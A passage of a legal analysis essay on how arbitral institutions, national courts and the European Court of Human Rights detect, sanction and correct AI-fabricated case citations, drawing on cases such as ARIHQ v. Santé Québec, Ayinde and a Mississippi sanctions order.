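| Vienna (VIAC) note, 2025 | Follow professional rules and take responsibility for AI output | Take responsibility for AI output |
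| Korean (KCAB) rules, 2026 | Nothing beyond a discussion with the tribunal | Preferably discuss AI with the parties early on |
| ICC rules, 2026 | No provision on AI | No provision on AI |

Most of these texts are binding only if the parties or the tribunal adopt them. The Stockholm guide expressly avoids imposing specific obligations, and the Vienna note is mainly meant to encourage discussion between the parties, according to Lewis Silkin's *AI in arbitration* (2026). The Korean rules do bind the parties who choose them, but their provisions on AI only encourage a discussion.

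The Ciarb guideline is the most practical of these texts because it comes with a model agreement and a model procedural order. Under the agreement, parties must use "reasonable efforts" to independently verify the sources and accuracy of AI output. They must correct any errors before filing a document, or afterwards if they only find them then. They also agree to help the tribunal investigate an AI tool, if necessary by handing over their prompts.

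The longer version of the model order does not require participants to certify that their citations are genuine. It does require them to disclose any "High Risk AI Use", which includes uses that could seriously undermine the integrity of the procedure, and to identify the passages that generative AI drafted. They must also certify that the tool has not leaked confidential information. A tribunal could therefore adopt the order word for word and still have no signed statement that anyone had checked the case law.

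The guideline also stops arbitrators from regulating a party's "private" use of AI if that use does not interfere with the proceedings and local courts generally allow it. A lawyer might argue that legal research is private. This argument should fail once an invented judgment reaches the tribunal, because the error then interferes with the proceedings. But the argument could make arbitrators reluctant to ask about AI before they have grounds for suspicion.

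Under the guidelines of the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center, parties need not disclose ordinary AI use, although the tool's name, version and settings, how it was used, and the full prompt and output may be worth disclosing in some cases. Freshfields' *AI-generated procedural challenges in international arbitration*, which describes this approach, expects lawyers to resist disclosing internal use by arguing that it resembles using a search engine. The ban on fabricating evidence, which Freshfields' *Principles guiding the use of AI in arbitral proceedings* traces to Guideline 5, seems aimed at deliberate misuse of AI, so it applies more clearly to a forged invoice than to a precedent that a lawyer never looked up.

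Freshfields suggests that tribunals require parties to certify that a human has reviewed every submission for factual and legal accuracy, ideally from Procedural Order No. 1, the tribunal's first set of directions. This is probably the best available solution, because the order binds both sides whatever their home bars require and can specify in advance how the tribunal will treat a false citation.

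The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) in Paris is one of the busiest arbitration institutions, and its new rules, in force since 1 June 2026, do not mention AI. Wolters Kluwer's *The New ICC Rules Are Not Silent About Their Own AI Silence* argues that they govern it anyway. The parties or the tribunal can set rules for matters the ICC rules do not cover. Arbitrators must also make every effort to produce an enforceable award, and relying on unverified AI output puts that award at risk.

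The same article bases a test for AI on the ICC's guidance on tribunal secretaries, who assist arbitrators with a case. Secretaries may do legal research and check citations but may not take over the decision. Applied to AI, this test would leave searching and translation unrestricted, allow summaries and legal memoranda if the arbitrator discloses and verifies them, and forbid AI from weighing the evidence or producing the award's reasoning.

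This reading makes sense for arbitrators, even if the duty to produce an enforceable award looks like standard wording, an objection the article anticipates. But a general duty on arbitrators to protect the award gives lawyers little guidance unless the tribunal orders them to verify their citations, as the ICC rules allow. The ICC has set up a task force on AI, and Jones Day's *The 2026 Revisions to the ICC Arbitration Rules Enter Into Force* (2026) reported that an updated guidance note would accompany the new rules.

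The ICC also reviews draft awards before the arbitrators issue them. Looking up every cited authority at that stage would take little effort and could catch invented ones in the award, but too late for the opposing party to answer them.

Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026) surveyed nine arbitration bodies and noted that not every institution has guidance on AI. ICSID, the World Bank body that administers many disputes between investors and states, does not seem to have published any. In an ICSID case, the duty to check citations would therefore have to come from the tribunal's orders or the lawyers' professional rules.

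### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

The best-documented case of invented authorities in arbitration involves an award that Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled on 22 April 2026, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). Mayer Brown calls it the first publicly reported annulment of an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

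Centre de Santé Osman, which provided housing for adults, claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority in Montreal. It said it had kept places available from August 2019 but received no payment before the first resident arrived in July 2022. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. A national agreement allowed 90 days to send a written notice of dispute, but ARIHQ, the association representing Osman, did not send one until August 2024.

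The agreement required the two sides to choose a single arbitrator from a list of ten. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, held a half-day hearing in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice was late.

Jeanniot's own reasoning cited five legal sources, and none of them existed:

- an article by the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand, with a quotation about the difference between two kinds of time limit
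- two decisions of the Quebec Court of Appeal, one supposedly between Montreal and its blue-collar union and the other about a school board
- a Superior Court decision involving the Yellow Pages company
- an arbitral award about the Sainte-Justine hospital

The three court decisions had realistic reference numbers, such as 2005 QCCA 591, but each number belonged to an unrelated case. Quebec's legal information service, SOQUIJ, confirmed that the hospital award did not exist. A similar number led to a real ruling about a Concordia University employee who had missed a 30-day deadline. Jeanniot had cited the hospital award to show that an arbitrator had accepted a 30-day limit in a contract, but the university employee's deadline came from the Labour Code, so the real ruling would not have supported that point.

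ARIHQ and Osman first argued that the award violated public policy because Quebec law forbids contracts from changing the three-year limitation period. Sheehan rejected this argument because a court reviewing an award cannot correct the arbitrator's legal errors, even about mandatory law. The Court of Appeal had also already upheld a contract that required notice of a claim within 120 days, so Jeanniot's result was not contrary to public policy.

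The second argument succeeded. Quebec courts can annul an award if the arbitrator seriously breached the applicable procedure. The judge must consider how the breach affected the integrity of the process and the award itself. The health authority pointed out that the law does not list AI use as a ground for annulment. Sheehan agreed, but found that delegating the arbitrator's task was a breach.

He reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's decision. Writing the reasons is part of deciding, because an arbitrator who tries to justify a first impression often finds that it is wrong. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret. They may use researchers, clerks and translation aids, but they must remain responsible for the reasons.

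The authority argued that the court needed an expert to establish that Jeanniot had used AI. Sheehan disagreed, because the ordinary civil standard of proof applied and the references showed that the cases did not exist. All the legal sources supporting Jeanniot's reasoning were invented, and Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his powers as arbitrator and failed to review the result.

According to Mayer Brown, Jeanniot gave the trade publication Global Arbitration Review a different account. He said he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, without meaning to change the reasoning. He admitted he had not checked the authorities and said he had relied on the service in good faith.

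If that is true, "delegated" is a rather strong word for what he did, since the AI tool would have supplied support for a decision he had already made. But his account also means that the award cited precedents that had played no part in his decision. The parties could not appeal, so the written reasons were their main way to find out whether he had taken the law seriously.

The most doubtful part of the judgment is Sheehan's finding that the breach probably had an important impact on the outcome. She reasoned that a proper check might have led Jeanniot to reconsider. But Jeanniot might well have found the 120-day case, a genuine precedent for enforcing notice periods, and dismissed the claim anyway. Still, an arbitrator in another dispute had reached the opposite result on the same question, so the answer was not obvious. The annulment seems right because all five authorities were false,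 but it would be much harder to justify if one had been real and on point.

Sheehan stressed that false references or AI drafting will not always lead to annulment, for instance if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a minor issue. He ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. Osman therefore won a second hearing but not its money, and the new arbitrator could still find that the notice was late.

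### Why a Quebec case matters abroad

ARIHQ was a dispute between Quebec organisations under Quebec law, and the ruling does not bind foreign courts. It matters elsewhere because many other countries allow annulment on similar grounds. Under the New York Convention, the treaty that requires more than 170 states to enforce foreign awards, a court may refuse to enforce an award if the procedure departed from the parties' agreement. The UNCITRAL Model Law, a template that many countries have used for their arbitration statutes, contains a similar ground for annulment.

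Gleiss Lutz's *When the Arbitrator Uses ChatGPT & Co* notes that the German provision comes from the same article of the Model Law but also requires that the breach presumably affected the award. According to Noerr's *KI im Schiedsverfahren*, German courts would probably reach a comparable result, including when asked to enforce a foreign award. A company that wins an award in Singapore might therefore be unable to enforce it in Frankfurt if the arbitrator relied on invented precedents.

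Few arbitration clauses mention AI, so it can be unclear what agreement the arbitrator has broken. Sheehan avoided this problem by treating the choice of an arbitrator as a choice of who would write the decision. Parties who adopt Ciarb's model agreement would have a simpler argument, because the agreement forbids arbitrators to rely on AI output without independently verifying the sources.

An English court could find that an arbitrator who introduced invented authorities without letting the parties comment had treated them unfairly, according to Mayer Brown. The loser would have to show that the tribunal might well have decided differently without the invented authorities. The winner could not rely on the rule about objecting in time, since the parties had no earlier chance to object to a citation that first appeared in the award. In France, only a natural person can act as arbitrator,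 so a party could challenge the award by trying to prove that AI had effectively decided the case.

Consent to AI drafting may complicate objections to an award. The American Arbitration Association offers an "AI Arbitrator" for construction disputes that need no witnesses. The system drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and corrects where necessary. Parties who choose this service have little basis to complain that software helped write the reasons, but they would still have a strong complaint if the human arbitrator approved five nonexistent sources.

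### The challenge to the Valve award

The argument is much harder to make without invented authorities, as an American challenge shows. Several customers had brought claims against Valve, which runs the online game store Steam. Globes' *Can AI "illusions" invalidate an arbitration award?* describes ten days of hearings in December 2024, during which the arbitrator mentioned wanting to finish the award before an upcoming trip to the Galápagos Islands. The parties received the award in the first week of January, on the day the arbitrator left.

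One customer, LaPaglia, asked a federal court in California to set aside the arbitration award. He argued that it contained false claims, some of which nobody had raised in the arbitration, and that its vague wording, repetition and faulty generalisations suggested the arbitrator had used AI. He had also asked ChatGPT, and its answer supported his suspicion. In his view, an arbitrator who outsources the decision to software exceeds the powers the parties granted, just like one who outsources it to another person.

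A&O Shearman reports that the court dismissed the case on jurisdictional grounds without considering the argument about AI. The dismissal therefore neither supports nor contradicts the Quebec ruling.

LaPaglia's evidence was also much weaker. Anyone can look up 2005 QCCA 591 and find a different case, but arbitrators wrote vague and repetitive awards long before chatbots existed, and ChatGPT's output about who wrote a text proves very little. Facts that nobody had raised would be more troubling, though an overworked arbitrator can also confuse the record without AI. Gleiss Lutz expects the hardest future cases to be ones where AI shaped the award but left no obvious hallucinations. If an arbitrator let a chatbot write the reasons and then checked every citation, the losing party would have little more evidence than LaPaglia had.

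## How national courts find and punish fabricated citations, and how international courts differ

National courts discuss fabricated citations in published rulings, while arbitrators mostly deal with them in private. The courts' rulings are the best public evidence of who notices a fabrication, what happens to the lawyer, and whether anyone can repair the damage.

Damien Charlotin's database contained 1,600 examples of errors from 35 countries in June 2026, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). His data showed an eightfold rise in these errors over the previous 12 months. The United States accounted for 1,116 examples, Canada for 173, Australia for 74 and Britain for 59. These four countries made up 89% of the total, and the other 31 accounted for the remaining 178 examples.

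That does not mean American lawyers are the most careless. An error enters the database only if somebody notices it, a court writes about it, and somebody brings the ruling to Charlotin's attention. American courts publish many rulings, all in English. If a judge in Bucharest ignored an invented precedent without mentioning it, Romania's count would not rise. The total also includes people who represent themselves, so it cannot show how common the problem is among lawyers.

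International bodies are especially easy to miss, since even the Strasbourg Court has published only a press release about the Romanian lawyer.

### Ayinde and Al-Haroun

The leading English ruling, *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), covers two unrelated cases involving invented judgments. An opponent exposed them in one case, and the judge did so in the other. Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson then decided both cases together in the High Court of Justice.

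Ayinde wanted the London borough of Haringey to house him while it reviewed its decision that he had no priority need. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five judgments that do not exist. One of them, *El Gendi*, had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the law "requires" councils to provide housing during such a review, but the word in the statute is "may".

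The council's solicitor could not find the five cases and wrote to Ayinde's law centre on 4 February 2025, then again two weeks later. The law centre repeatedly asked the barrister for copies, which she never produced. In March it sent the council a reply she had drafted, dismissing the problem as "cosmetic errors" and declining to explain it. The council then applied for a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers personally pay costs their misconduct has caused.

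The barrister told the first judge, Mr Justice Ritchie, that she had "dragged and dropped" *El Gendi* from her own list of cases. He did not believe her, because the case does not exist and so could not have come from the research she described. Ritchie ordered her and the law centre to pay £2,000 each and referred the matter to their regulators. The council had housed Ayinde by then, so the false citations did not stop him from getting housing.

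The barrister denied using AI for her research, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. Sharp and Johnson reasoned that she had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and then denied it in a witness statement. Either would be contempt of court, which can lead to two years in prison.

The judges nevertheless decided not to start contempt proceedings. Some of the facts would have been hard to settle in that kind of hearing, and the people who trained and supervised her might share the blame. She was also very junior and already faced an investigation by her regulator. The judges warned other lawyers not to treat the decision as a precedent. They also referred the solicitor who ran the law centre to his regulator, because he had responded inadequately to the council's letters.

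In the second case, Al-Haroun was suing Qatar National Bank and a related company for £89.4 million. He did legal research with public AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. The judge, Mrs Justice Dias, had an assistant check the 45 citations. Eighteen of the cases did not exist, and many of the real ones lacked the quoted passages or were irrelevant to the application.

One of the invented rulings was attributed to Dias herself. Sharp and Johnson took this as a sign that the solicitor had not known the rulings were fake, since an attempt to deceive Dias with a judgment she had never written was bound to fail. They therefore did not consider him in contempt but referred him to his regulator.

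The barrister cited five invented cases and the solicitor eighteen, but the barrister came closer to prosecution because the judges could not accept her explanations, whereas the solicitor admitted what had happened. Negligence is not enough for contempt in England. A lawyer who files an unchecked AI draft, honestly believing it is accurate, and admits this when asked would probably not be found in contempt. That lawyer could still have to pay costs and face a regulator, and Sharp thought public criticism alone would rarely be enough.

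### The Mississippi ban

A year after *Ayinde*, an American federal judge gave two lawyers the same length of ban that the Strasbourg Court would impose in November. The dispute was over legal fees that Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, said the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, owed him. The Star's *Lawyers barred for AI-generated citations to fake cases* (2026) connects the fees to a solar power project.

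In November 2025, lawyers for Withers and for the city filed briefs that cited invented cases, two from Withers's side and four from the city's. Judge Sharion Aycock could not find the cases and ordered all four lawyers to explain themselves. The US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi (2025) also told the city's lawyers to bring two copies of each of their four cases to the hearing, a simple way to test whether the cases existed. Instead, both sides admitted that they had used AI without checking its output and asked to file corrected briefs.

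Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who wrote the filings and a Mississippi lawyer who sponsored that colleague's temporary admission to the court. Withers's out-of-state lawyer had used a drafting program called First Drafts and said she had not known that AI could invent cases. Aycock did not believe her. The city's out-of-state lawyer had used research software that she knew was not designed for Mississippi law, and had ignored her firm's policy of checking its output. The two Mississippi lawyers had allowed their signatures on filings they had not checked.

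Aycock imposed the penalties on 8 June in the *Sanctions Order* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi. She barred the two out-of-state lawyers from her court for two years and fined them $2,500 and $3,500. The Mississippi lawyers had to pay $1,000 each, which brought the total to $8,000. She removed all four from the case and referred them to their disciplinary bodies.

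This is the closest parallel to the Romanian case. Both bans last two years, cover one court, and leave the lawyers free to practise at home unless their own bars act. The main legal difference is that Aycock found bad faith, while the Strasbourg press release reports no such finding. But Aycock thought that relying on AI output without any verification was enough to support that finding, although she also considered other circumstances. The Strasbourg Chamber likewise relied heavily on the finding that the lawyer had not checked some references at all. The two courts therefore condemned much the same conduct, though they described it differently.

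In Mississippi, a lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for it, so the co-signers lost the case and paid fines. But the Strasbourg order did not penalize the second representative.

The Mississippi order also harmed the clients more than the Strasbourg ban did. Aycock cancelled the trial planned for March 2026, and both sides lost all their lawyers and had 60 days to find new ones. She warned Withers that she would dismiss his claim unless he found a lawyer or chose to represent himself by 7 August. The Strasbourg applicants kept one of their two representatives.

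However, the city's out-of-state lawyer may have lost very little work because of the ban, since she said this was her only Mississippi case. Being named in a public order probably hurt her more. The Strasbourg Court did not name the Romanian lawyer.

### Who notices

Opponents have the strongest reason to look up a citation, and in *Ayinde* the council's solicitor did so. In *Bandla*, another English case from 2025, a former solicitor appealed against being struck off. His opponent, the solicitors' regulator, discovered that 25 of the cases he cited did not exist (D'Avola, *The Curious Case of the Cases That Were Not*). The judge struck out his grounds of appeal.

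But opponents often miss false citations. In Mississippi, both sides cited invented cases, and all four lawyers first learned of them from Aycock's order. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an asylum case in the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, the family's opening brief cited two nonexistent cases, and the US government's reply did not mention them. One of the family's own lawyers noticed the false citations while preparing for the hearing.

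The judges then found more errors, including false descriptions of real cases in a second brief. They also looked at two other cases from the same law firm and found five more citations to nonexistent judgments. One was "Eduardo v. Garland", which had already appeared in the asylum brief. A court can compare filings by the same lawyer much more easily than an opponent can, because an opponent usually sees only one case.

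In Strasbourg, the government's lawyers, the Registry and the judge rapporteur all read the observations. But the rules do not seem to give anyone the specific task of checking the parties' citations, so whether anyone looks up a cited case may depend on whether it matters to the draft judgment.

These readers have a big advantage over most national judges because they are checking their own court's case law. Dias did not need a database to know that she had never given the ruling attributed to her. A Registry lawyer who has worked on asylum cases for ten years is in nearly the same position when an unfamiliar Grand Chamber judgment on asylum turns up in an applicant's observations. Aycock had to look for supposed rulings of Mississippi's Supreme Court and its Court of Appeals, as well as her own federal district court.

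This advantage disappears when an applicant cites an invented national judgment. The Registry employs lawyers from many countries, but the government's lawyers are most likely to know that, for example, a Romanian appeal ruling is fake. The Court therefore depends on its own staff to detect invented Strasbourg judgments and on the respondent government to detect invented national ones.

Misused citations are harder to detect than invented cases. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit thought they might be more dangerous in the long run, partly because some are difficult to tell apart from bad legal reasoning. An opponent who knows the case law may argue that the precedent does not apply without realising that a chatbot supplied it. The error might do no harm in that case, but it would never appear in a count of AI mistakes.

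### Fines, costs and bans

American courts punish similar errors unevenly. In April 2026, the Seventh Circuit federal appeals court only admonished an immigration lawyer whose brief showed signs of AI hallucination, according to Law360's *Attorney Escapes With Admonishment After 7th Circuit Fake Citations* (2026). Two months later, the same court fined another immigration lawyer $5,000 for two briefs full of false quotations and citations from ChatGPT, according to Sawicki's *7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's Atty For ChatGPT Misuse* (2026).

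The lawyers in *LNU* received a harsher penalty mainly because of what they did after discovering the errors. They told the court that the two invented cases were typing mistakes and offered real cases with similar names. They replaced "Lay v. Holder" with *Lai v. Holder*, for example, but the real judgment did not support the argument either. At the hearing, one of them repeatedly denied that anyone had used AI. It later emerged that a law graduate without a licence had written the brief and that no licensed lawyer had read the cited cases.

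The appeals court suspended both lawyers for six months, and each had to pay $2,500. The court said their punishment might have been lighter if they had admitted the AI use and apologised when they first corrected the brief. For two years, every lawyer at their firm must attach a sworn statement to each filing, saying whether they used AI and confirming that the signer has checked every citation and quotation, according to *A.I. FLAMEOUT Lawyers Clipped for Hallucination Intoxication*.

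| Case | Main errors | Consequences for the lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| *Ayinde*, England, 2025 | Five invented judgments | £2,000 each from the barrister and the law centre; referral to regulators |
| *Al-Haroun*, England, 2025 | 18 invented judgments among 45 citations | Referral to the regulator |
| Seventh Circuit, April 2026 | Signs of AI hallucination | Admonishment |
| Seventh Circuit, June 2026 | False quotations and citations in two briefs | $5,000 fine |
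| *LNU*, Ninth Circuit, 2026 | Invented cases and quotations, then false explanations | $2,500 each; six-month suspensions; sworn statements for two years |
| *Withers*, Mississippi, 2026 | Six invented cases, from both sides | $8,000 in fines; four removals; two two-year bans; referral to bars |
| Strasbourg, 2026 | Invented cases and paragraphs, misused case law | Two-year exclusion |

Penalties depend little on the number of invented cases and more on whether the lawyer was candid, had repeated the misconduct or had been warned before. Aycock noted that the federal courts in her region did not yet have a common framework for AI cases. She also considered whether each lawyer had taken responsibility and helped to repair the damage. The English court lists similar factors, along with the time and money that other people lost.

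By these standards, the Romanian lawyer had a mixed record. She admitted using AI, while the English barrister and the *LNU* lawyers at first did not. But she called the mistakes "citation errors", much as the English barrister had written of "cosmetic errors" and the *LNU* lawyers of typing mistakes. Like national judges, the Strasbourg Chamber evidently had little patience with such descriptions.

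National courts have also rejected the excuse that the law was right even if the case was fake. The English barrister, the former solicitor in *Bandla* and the city's lawyer in Mississippi all tried it. Aycock agreed with another American court that finding a real precedent afterwards is "a stroke of pure luck". Lighter penalties for lawyers who turn out to be right about the law would tempt those who already feel sure of it to skip the check. The excuse would have been even weaker in Strasbourg, where some of the real judgments cited contradicted the argument they were meant to support.

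The Strasbourg Court has fewer penalties. It cannot make a lawyer pay the government's wasted costs, as Ritchie did, or fine a lawyer, as Aycock did, and its rules include nothing like the English power to start contempt proceedings. Apart from the milder measures in its rules, many of which fall on the client, it can use Rule 44D to exclude the lawyer from all cases or leave the matter to a national bar.

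International courts can be less sure than national courts that a lawyer's bar will act on a referral. An English judge refers a solicitor to one familiar regulator that regularly hears such cases. The Strasbourg Court deals with bars in 46 states, which may differ widely in their views on AI and in how seriously they take misconduct before a court abroad. It told the Romanian bars about the exclusion, but the press release does not mention a request for disciplinary action.

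The Strasbourg President could take a middle course, modelled on the Ninth Circuit's sworn statements, and restore an excluded lawyer's rights early if the lawyer promised to file a HUDOC link and a signed confirmation for every citation. Rule 44D seems to allow such a condition. Clients would get their lawyer back, and the Registry could check the lawyer's work quickly.

It is unclear to what extent harsher penalties would deter other lawyers. Withers's out-of-state lawyer apologised to Aycock in January 2026 but filed two more documents with invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that March. Known cases rose sharply while judges were imposing fines, though lawyers were also using AI far more. Even if a ban does not deter a lawyer, it stops them from filing anything more in the court concerned.

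### Where to look up a case

Sharp and Johnson named several reliable sources that English lawyers can search: the National Archives' free database of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable publishers. They gave little weight to the possibility that the barrister in *Ayinde* lacked access to paid services, because she could have used the free site or gone to her law library.

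People without a lawyer may not know that such sites exist. In *Harber*, a 2023 English tax case described in the High Court of Justice's ruling, a taxpayer relied on nine fabricated tribunal decisions. She asked how the tribunal could be sure that the tax authority's cases were real. The tribunal replied that the authority had supplied full copies and that anyone could read the judgments online.

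American case law is more scattered, and some citations refer only to a paid database. Three of the invented cases in Mississippi had "WL" numbers, which belong to the commercial database Westlaw. A small firm without a subscription would have to check them another way, perhaps through the court's own records.

Checking citations is much simpler in Strasbourg, because the lawyer, the government and the Registry can all search for the Court's judgments in HUDOC. The rest of the file is harder to check, because it may contain national judgments from any of 46 legal systems, often in a language that only some of the judges read. The Court's two official languages make it harder to check quotations, but they seldom make it harder to confirm that a case exists.

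Searches can also mislead because judges quote the fake citations they condemn. D'Avola, an editor of the Weekly Law Reports, points out that these still look like citations, so search tools may collect them along with the real ones. The barrister's lawyers in *Ayinde* searched the internet for her five cases and found them only in Ritchie's judgment and the reports about it. A search for *El Gendi* today will return results, which a careless lawyer or an AI tool could take as proof that the case is real.

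The Strasbourg Court avoided this problem by not publishing the names of the invented cases, which is a small benefit of its otherwise unhelpful silence. When the Court publishes a reasoned decision of this kind, it could clearly mark each false citation so that people and programs do not treat it as a precedent.

### Correcting an error before judgment

It is best to correct a false citation before a judge relies on it. Among these examples, Ireland now has the most detailed procedure, which grew out of a case in which a woman represented herself.

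In *Guerin v O'Doherty*, a journalist who wanted the courts to throw out a defamation claim against her used AI to write her submissions on appeal. Some of the cases she cited did not exist, and the other side's lawyers wasted time looking for them. The Irish Court of Appeal (2026) responded with principles for everyone who uses AI for research. They may use it responsibly, but must tell the court and the other side that they have done so, and must check that each case is genuine and at least arguably supports their point.

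The judge, Caroline Costello, did not hold the invented cases against the journalist, because she had not meant to mislead anyone and no guidance for people without lawyers existed when she wrote her submissions. The Law Society Gazette's *London court absolves mother after AI use* reports that an English family judge was similarly lenient with a mother who represented herself.

*Practice Direction HC142* (2026), by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, is slightly wrong about the Irish case. It lists the journalist's reliance on AI among the reasons she lost, but Costello had rejected all her grounds of appeal before turning to AI, and expressly drew no adverse conclusion from her use of it. The firm cites a real judgment with the correct number, so only a reader who opens the judgment will see the mistake, which a person could have made without AI.

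The President of the Irish High Court issued Practice Direction HC 142 in July 2026. It came into force on 1 September with a parallel direction for the Court of Appeal, according to the Courts Service's *New Practice Directions issued on the Responsible Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). HC 142 keeps most of Costello's principles but drops the general duty to disclose AI use. Parties must explain their use of AI only if the court asks, as in the Caribbean and Qatar.

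HC 142 requires a human to check the content. Curran and Clifford (2026) note that a second AI system's approval is not enough. McCann FitzGerald adds that the person checking may read original sources stored inside an AI tool. Witnesses must declare that AI did not produce or rephrase the substance of their evidence.

A party who finds an error in the other side's document should first raise it with that side, and go to the court only if that side does not respond properly within a reasonable time. Parties who find errors in their own documents must promptly tell everyone, explain what went wrong, and supply a clean version and one with the changes marked. They normally bear the costs. If parties do not comply, the court can disregard a document or strike out a claim. It can also make lawyers pay personally or refer them to their regulator.

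This procedure would have helped in *Ayinde*, where the council's solicitor raised the problem privately but the other side had no specific instructions for correcting it. It also addresses the trick in *LNU*, because a party must explain the error as well as replace the citation. A lawyer can still give a false explanation, but will then have fewer excuses later.

The Strasbourg Court could adopt most of this without giving up any of its flexibility. If the government could not find a cited case, it could write to the applicant's representative, who would have a fixed time to withdraw or correct the citation. The Registry would need to step in only if that failed. The practice directions currently contain no instructions for a representative who discovers an invented judgment after filing.

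A working group of the UK's Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil court procedure, is studying how lawyers use AI to prepare court documents. McCann FitzGerald reports that an update in June found strong consensus in favour of relying on existing professional rules. That makes sense for the duty to check, which lawyers already had, but it is less convincing for the procedure. The professional rules that Sharp and Johnson quoted do not specify whom an opponent should contact first or require a marked-up correction.

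### Correcting a judgment

If a national judge relies on an invented precedent, a higher court can usually correct the mistake. The losing party can appeal and show that the case does not exist. But that party has to notice the error in time, and appeals cost money.

D'Avola worries more about the judgments that nobody appeals. English law reporters and their editors check every citation before a judgment appears in their reports, but thousands of other judgments go online each year without that check. If one of them relies on an invented case, a lawyer may later cite that judgment in good faith and spread the false precedent. Checking only that the newer judgment exists would not reveal the invented case.

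The Strasbourg court has no ordinary appeal. Its rules and the Convention provide three ways to reopen or correct a judgment, but none is well suited to dealing with an invented precedent.

The first is referral to the Grand Chamber. A party has three months to request it, and the panel accepts only cases that raise a serious question about the Convention or a serious issue of general importance. A Chamber judgment that depended on a nonexistent precedent might qualify, because other states would rely on the judgment too. But referral is available only for Chamber judgments. Committee judgments are final at once, but most rest on settled case law, so an invented precedent is less likely to affect the result.

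A party can also ask the Court to revise a judgment after discovering a decisive fact that the Court did not know at the time and the party could not reasonably have known. A request based on an invented Strasbourg judgment would probably fail, since anyone could have looked for the judgment in HUDOC. A request based on an invented national judgment has a better chance, particularly if the party had no practical way to search for it.

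Finally, the Court can correct clerical errors, miscalculations and obvious mistakes, either on its own initiative or if a party asks within a month. It could use this power to change a wrong paragraph number or remove a superfluous reference, but not to fix a judgment whose reasoning relied on the false case, because the judges would then have to reconsider the result.

No published Strasbourg judgment is known to rely on a precedent that a chatbot invented. The risk from invented citations to the Court's own case law is probably small, because many people who know that case law read a Chamber judgment before it is published. But an error that did get through would be harder to correct than in most national systems, so observations are worth checking early.

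### Are international courts worse placed to check?

The most basic check on citations is probably easier for an international court than for a national one, at least in Strasbourg, despite the court's foreign lawyers, many languages and huge backlog.

A rough calculation shows why. The Court delivered 286 Chamber judgments in 2025. Suppose that each involved one set of applicant's observations with 30 Strasbourg citations, and that looking up a citation in HUDOC takes two minutes. Checking them all would take

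286 × 30 × 2 minutes = 286 hours,

or about eight weeks of one person's time. A program could do much of it faster. Even with the Court's backlog, that is hardly an impossible burden. Few national courts could check their lawyers' citations so cheaply, because their lawyers cite many courts and some of the sources cost money.

Checking whether each judgment supports the argument takes longer. If it takes 15 minutes per citation instead of two, the same documents need 2,145 hours, more than a year's work for one lawyer. The Registry's lawyers already do some of this reading when they prepare a case, but they would also have to read judgments they could otherwise ignore. The backlog is a good reason for the Court not to take on this extra work, and the sensible solution is to make the representative do it.

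The Court's main weakness is that it has few ways to penalise a lawyer and no ordinary appeal to correct an error it missed.

The assumption fits arbitration much better. Arbitrators may receive authorities from three or four legal systems, with no shared database and no permanent staff who know the case law. Unless the parties have to file copies of their authorities, such a tribunal has to find each case in an unfamiliar system before it can read it.

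## What the rules mean for applicants

A lawyer who files invented case law in Strasbourg risks losing future work there, but the client can lose time, money and possibly the case. Other applicants are harmed too, because the Court spends hours on false citations that it could have spent on their complaints. Neither the client nor the other applicants could easily have prevented this, since hardly anyone looks up the judgments their own lawyer cites.

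### Losing a lawyer in the middle of a case

Rule 44D does not oblige the Court to tell applicants that it is considering excluding their lawyer, and it is unclear how much the Romanian lawyer's clients knew before the final decision. Suppose a prisoner complains that the prison failed to treat her serious illness, and her lawyer answers the government's observations with an AI draft full of invented judgments. If she hears of the problem only when the Chamber excludes the lawyer, she loses months in which she could have looked for another one. It would be better for the Court to warn her when it first invites the lawyer to comment, even if that embarrasses a lawyer who is not excluded in the end.

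An applicant whose lawyer is banned needs a replacement unless a second representative stays on the case, as one did in the Romanian case, or the President of the Chamber allows her to continue alone. The new lawyer must normally write in English or French and should know the Convention, which narrows the choice for an applicant searching from detention. She may already have paid the first lawyer. The Court can grant legal aid at this stage, but the amounts are modest.

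The new lawyer then has to correct the observations. Strasbourg has no set procedure for this, so the lawyer would have to ask the President of the Chamber to accept a corrected text after the deadline. The Irish format for corrections would work well. Deleting the invented judgments may not be enough, because the lawyer also has to find a real precedent for any argument that relied on one, or drop the argument. The government will probably want to answer the new text, and an untreated illness can get worse in the meantime. The Court can give urgent cases priority, and this delay would be a good reason to do so.

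The judges may also read an applicant's sound complaint with suspicion. They have less reason for suspicion on the law, because they know the Convention and can apply the right precedents even if her lawyer cited none. Her medical records are as strong as before. The lawyer's account of the facts deserves more doubt, since a tool that produced a fake judgment could also have produced a false diagnosis date. A replacement lawyer can address this by linking every factual claim to a document in the file.

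### Applying alone with a chatbot

An exclusion order does not cover applicants who have no lawyer. A man in Ukraine might ask a free chatbot to help him complain that the authorities never enforced a court judgment in his favour. He can fill in the form in Ukrainian and does not have to cite any case law. If the chatbot adds two invented Strasbourg judgments, they will probably do little harm, because the Registry's lawyer will be more interested in what happened to him.

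Mistakes about deadlines or facts could also lose an applicant the case. In February 2022 the time limit for applying fell from six months to four. If a chatbot repeats the old limit, an applicant could apply in the fifth month, which is too late. It might also change "about a year" to the more precise-sounding "14 months". The Court rejected both applications in *Volozhanin* over false dates. An applicant who did not notice the change has not lied, but he would need to explain it convincingly. He should spend his time checking dates, amounts and attached documents, and could simply delete the case law.

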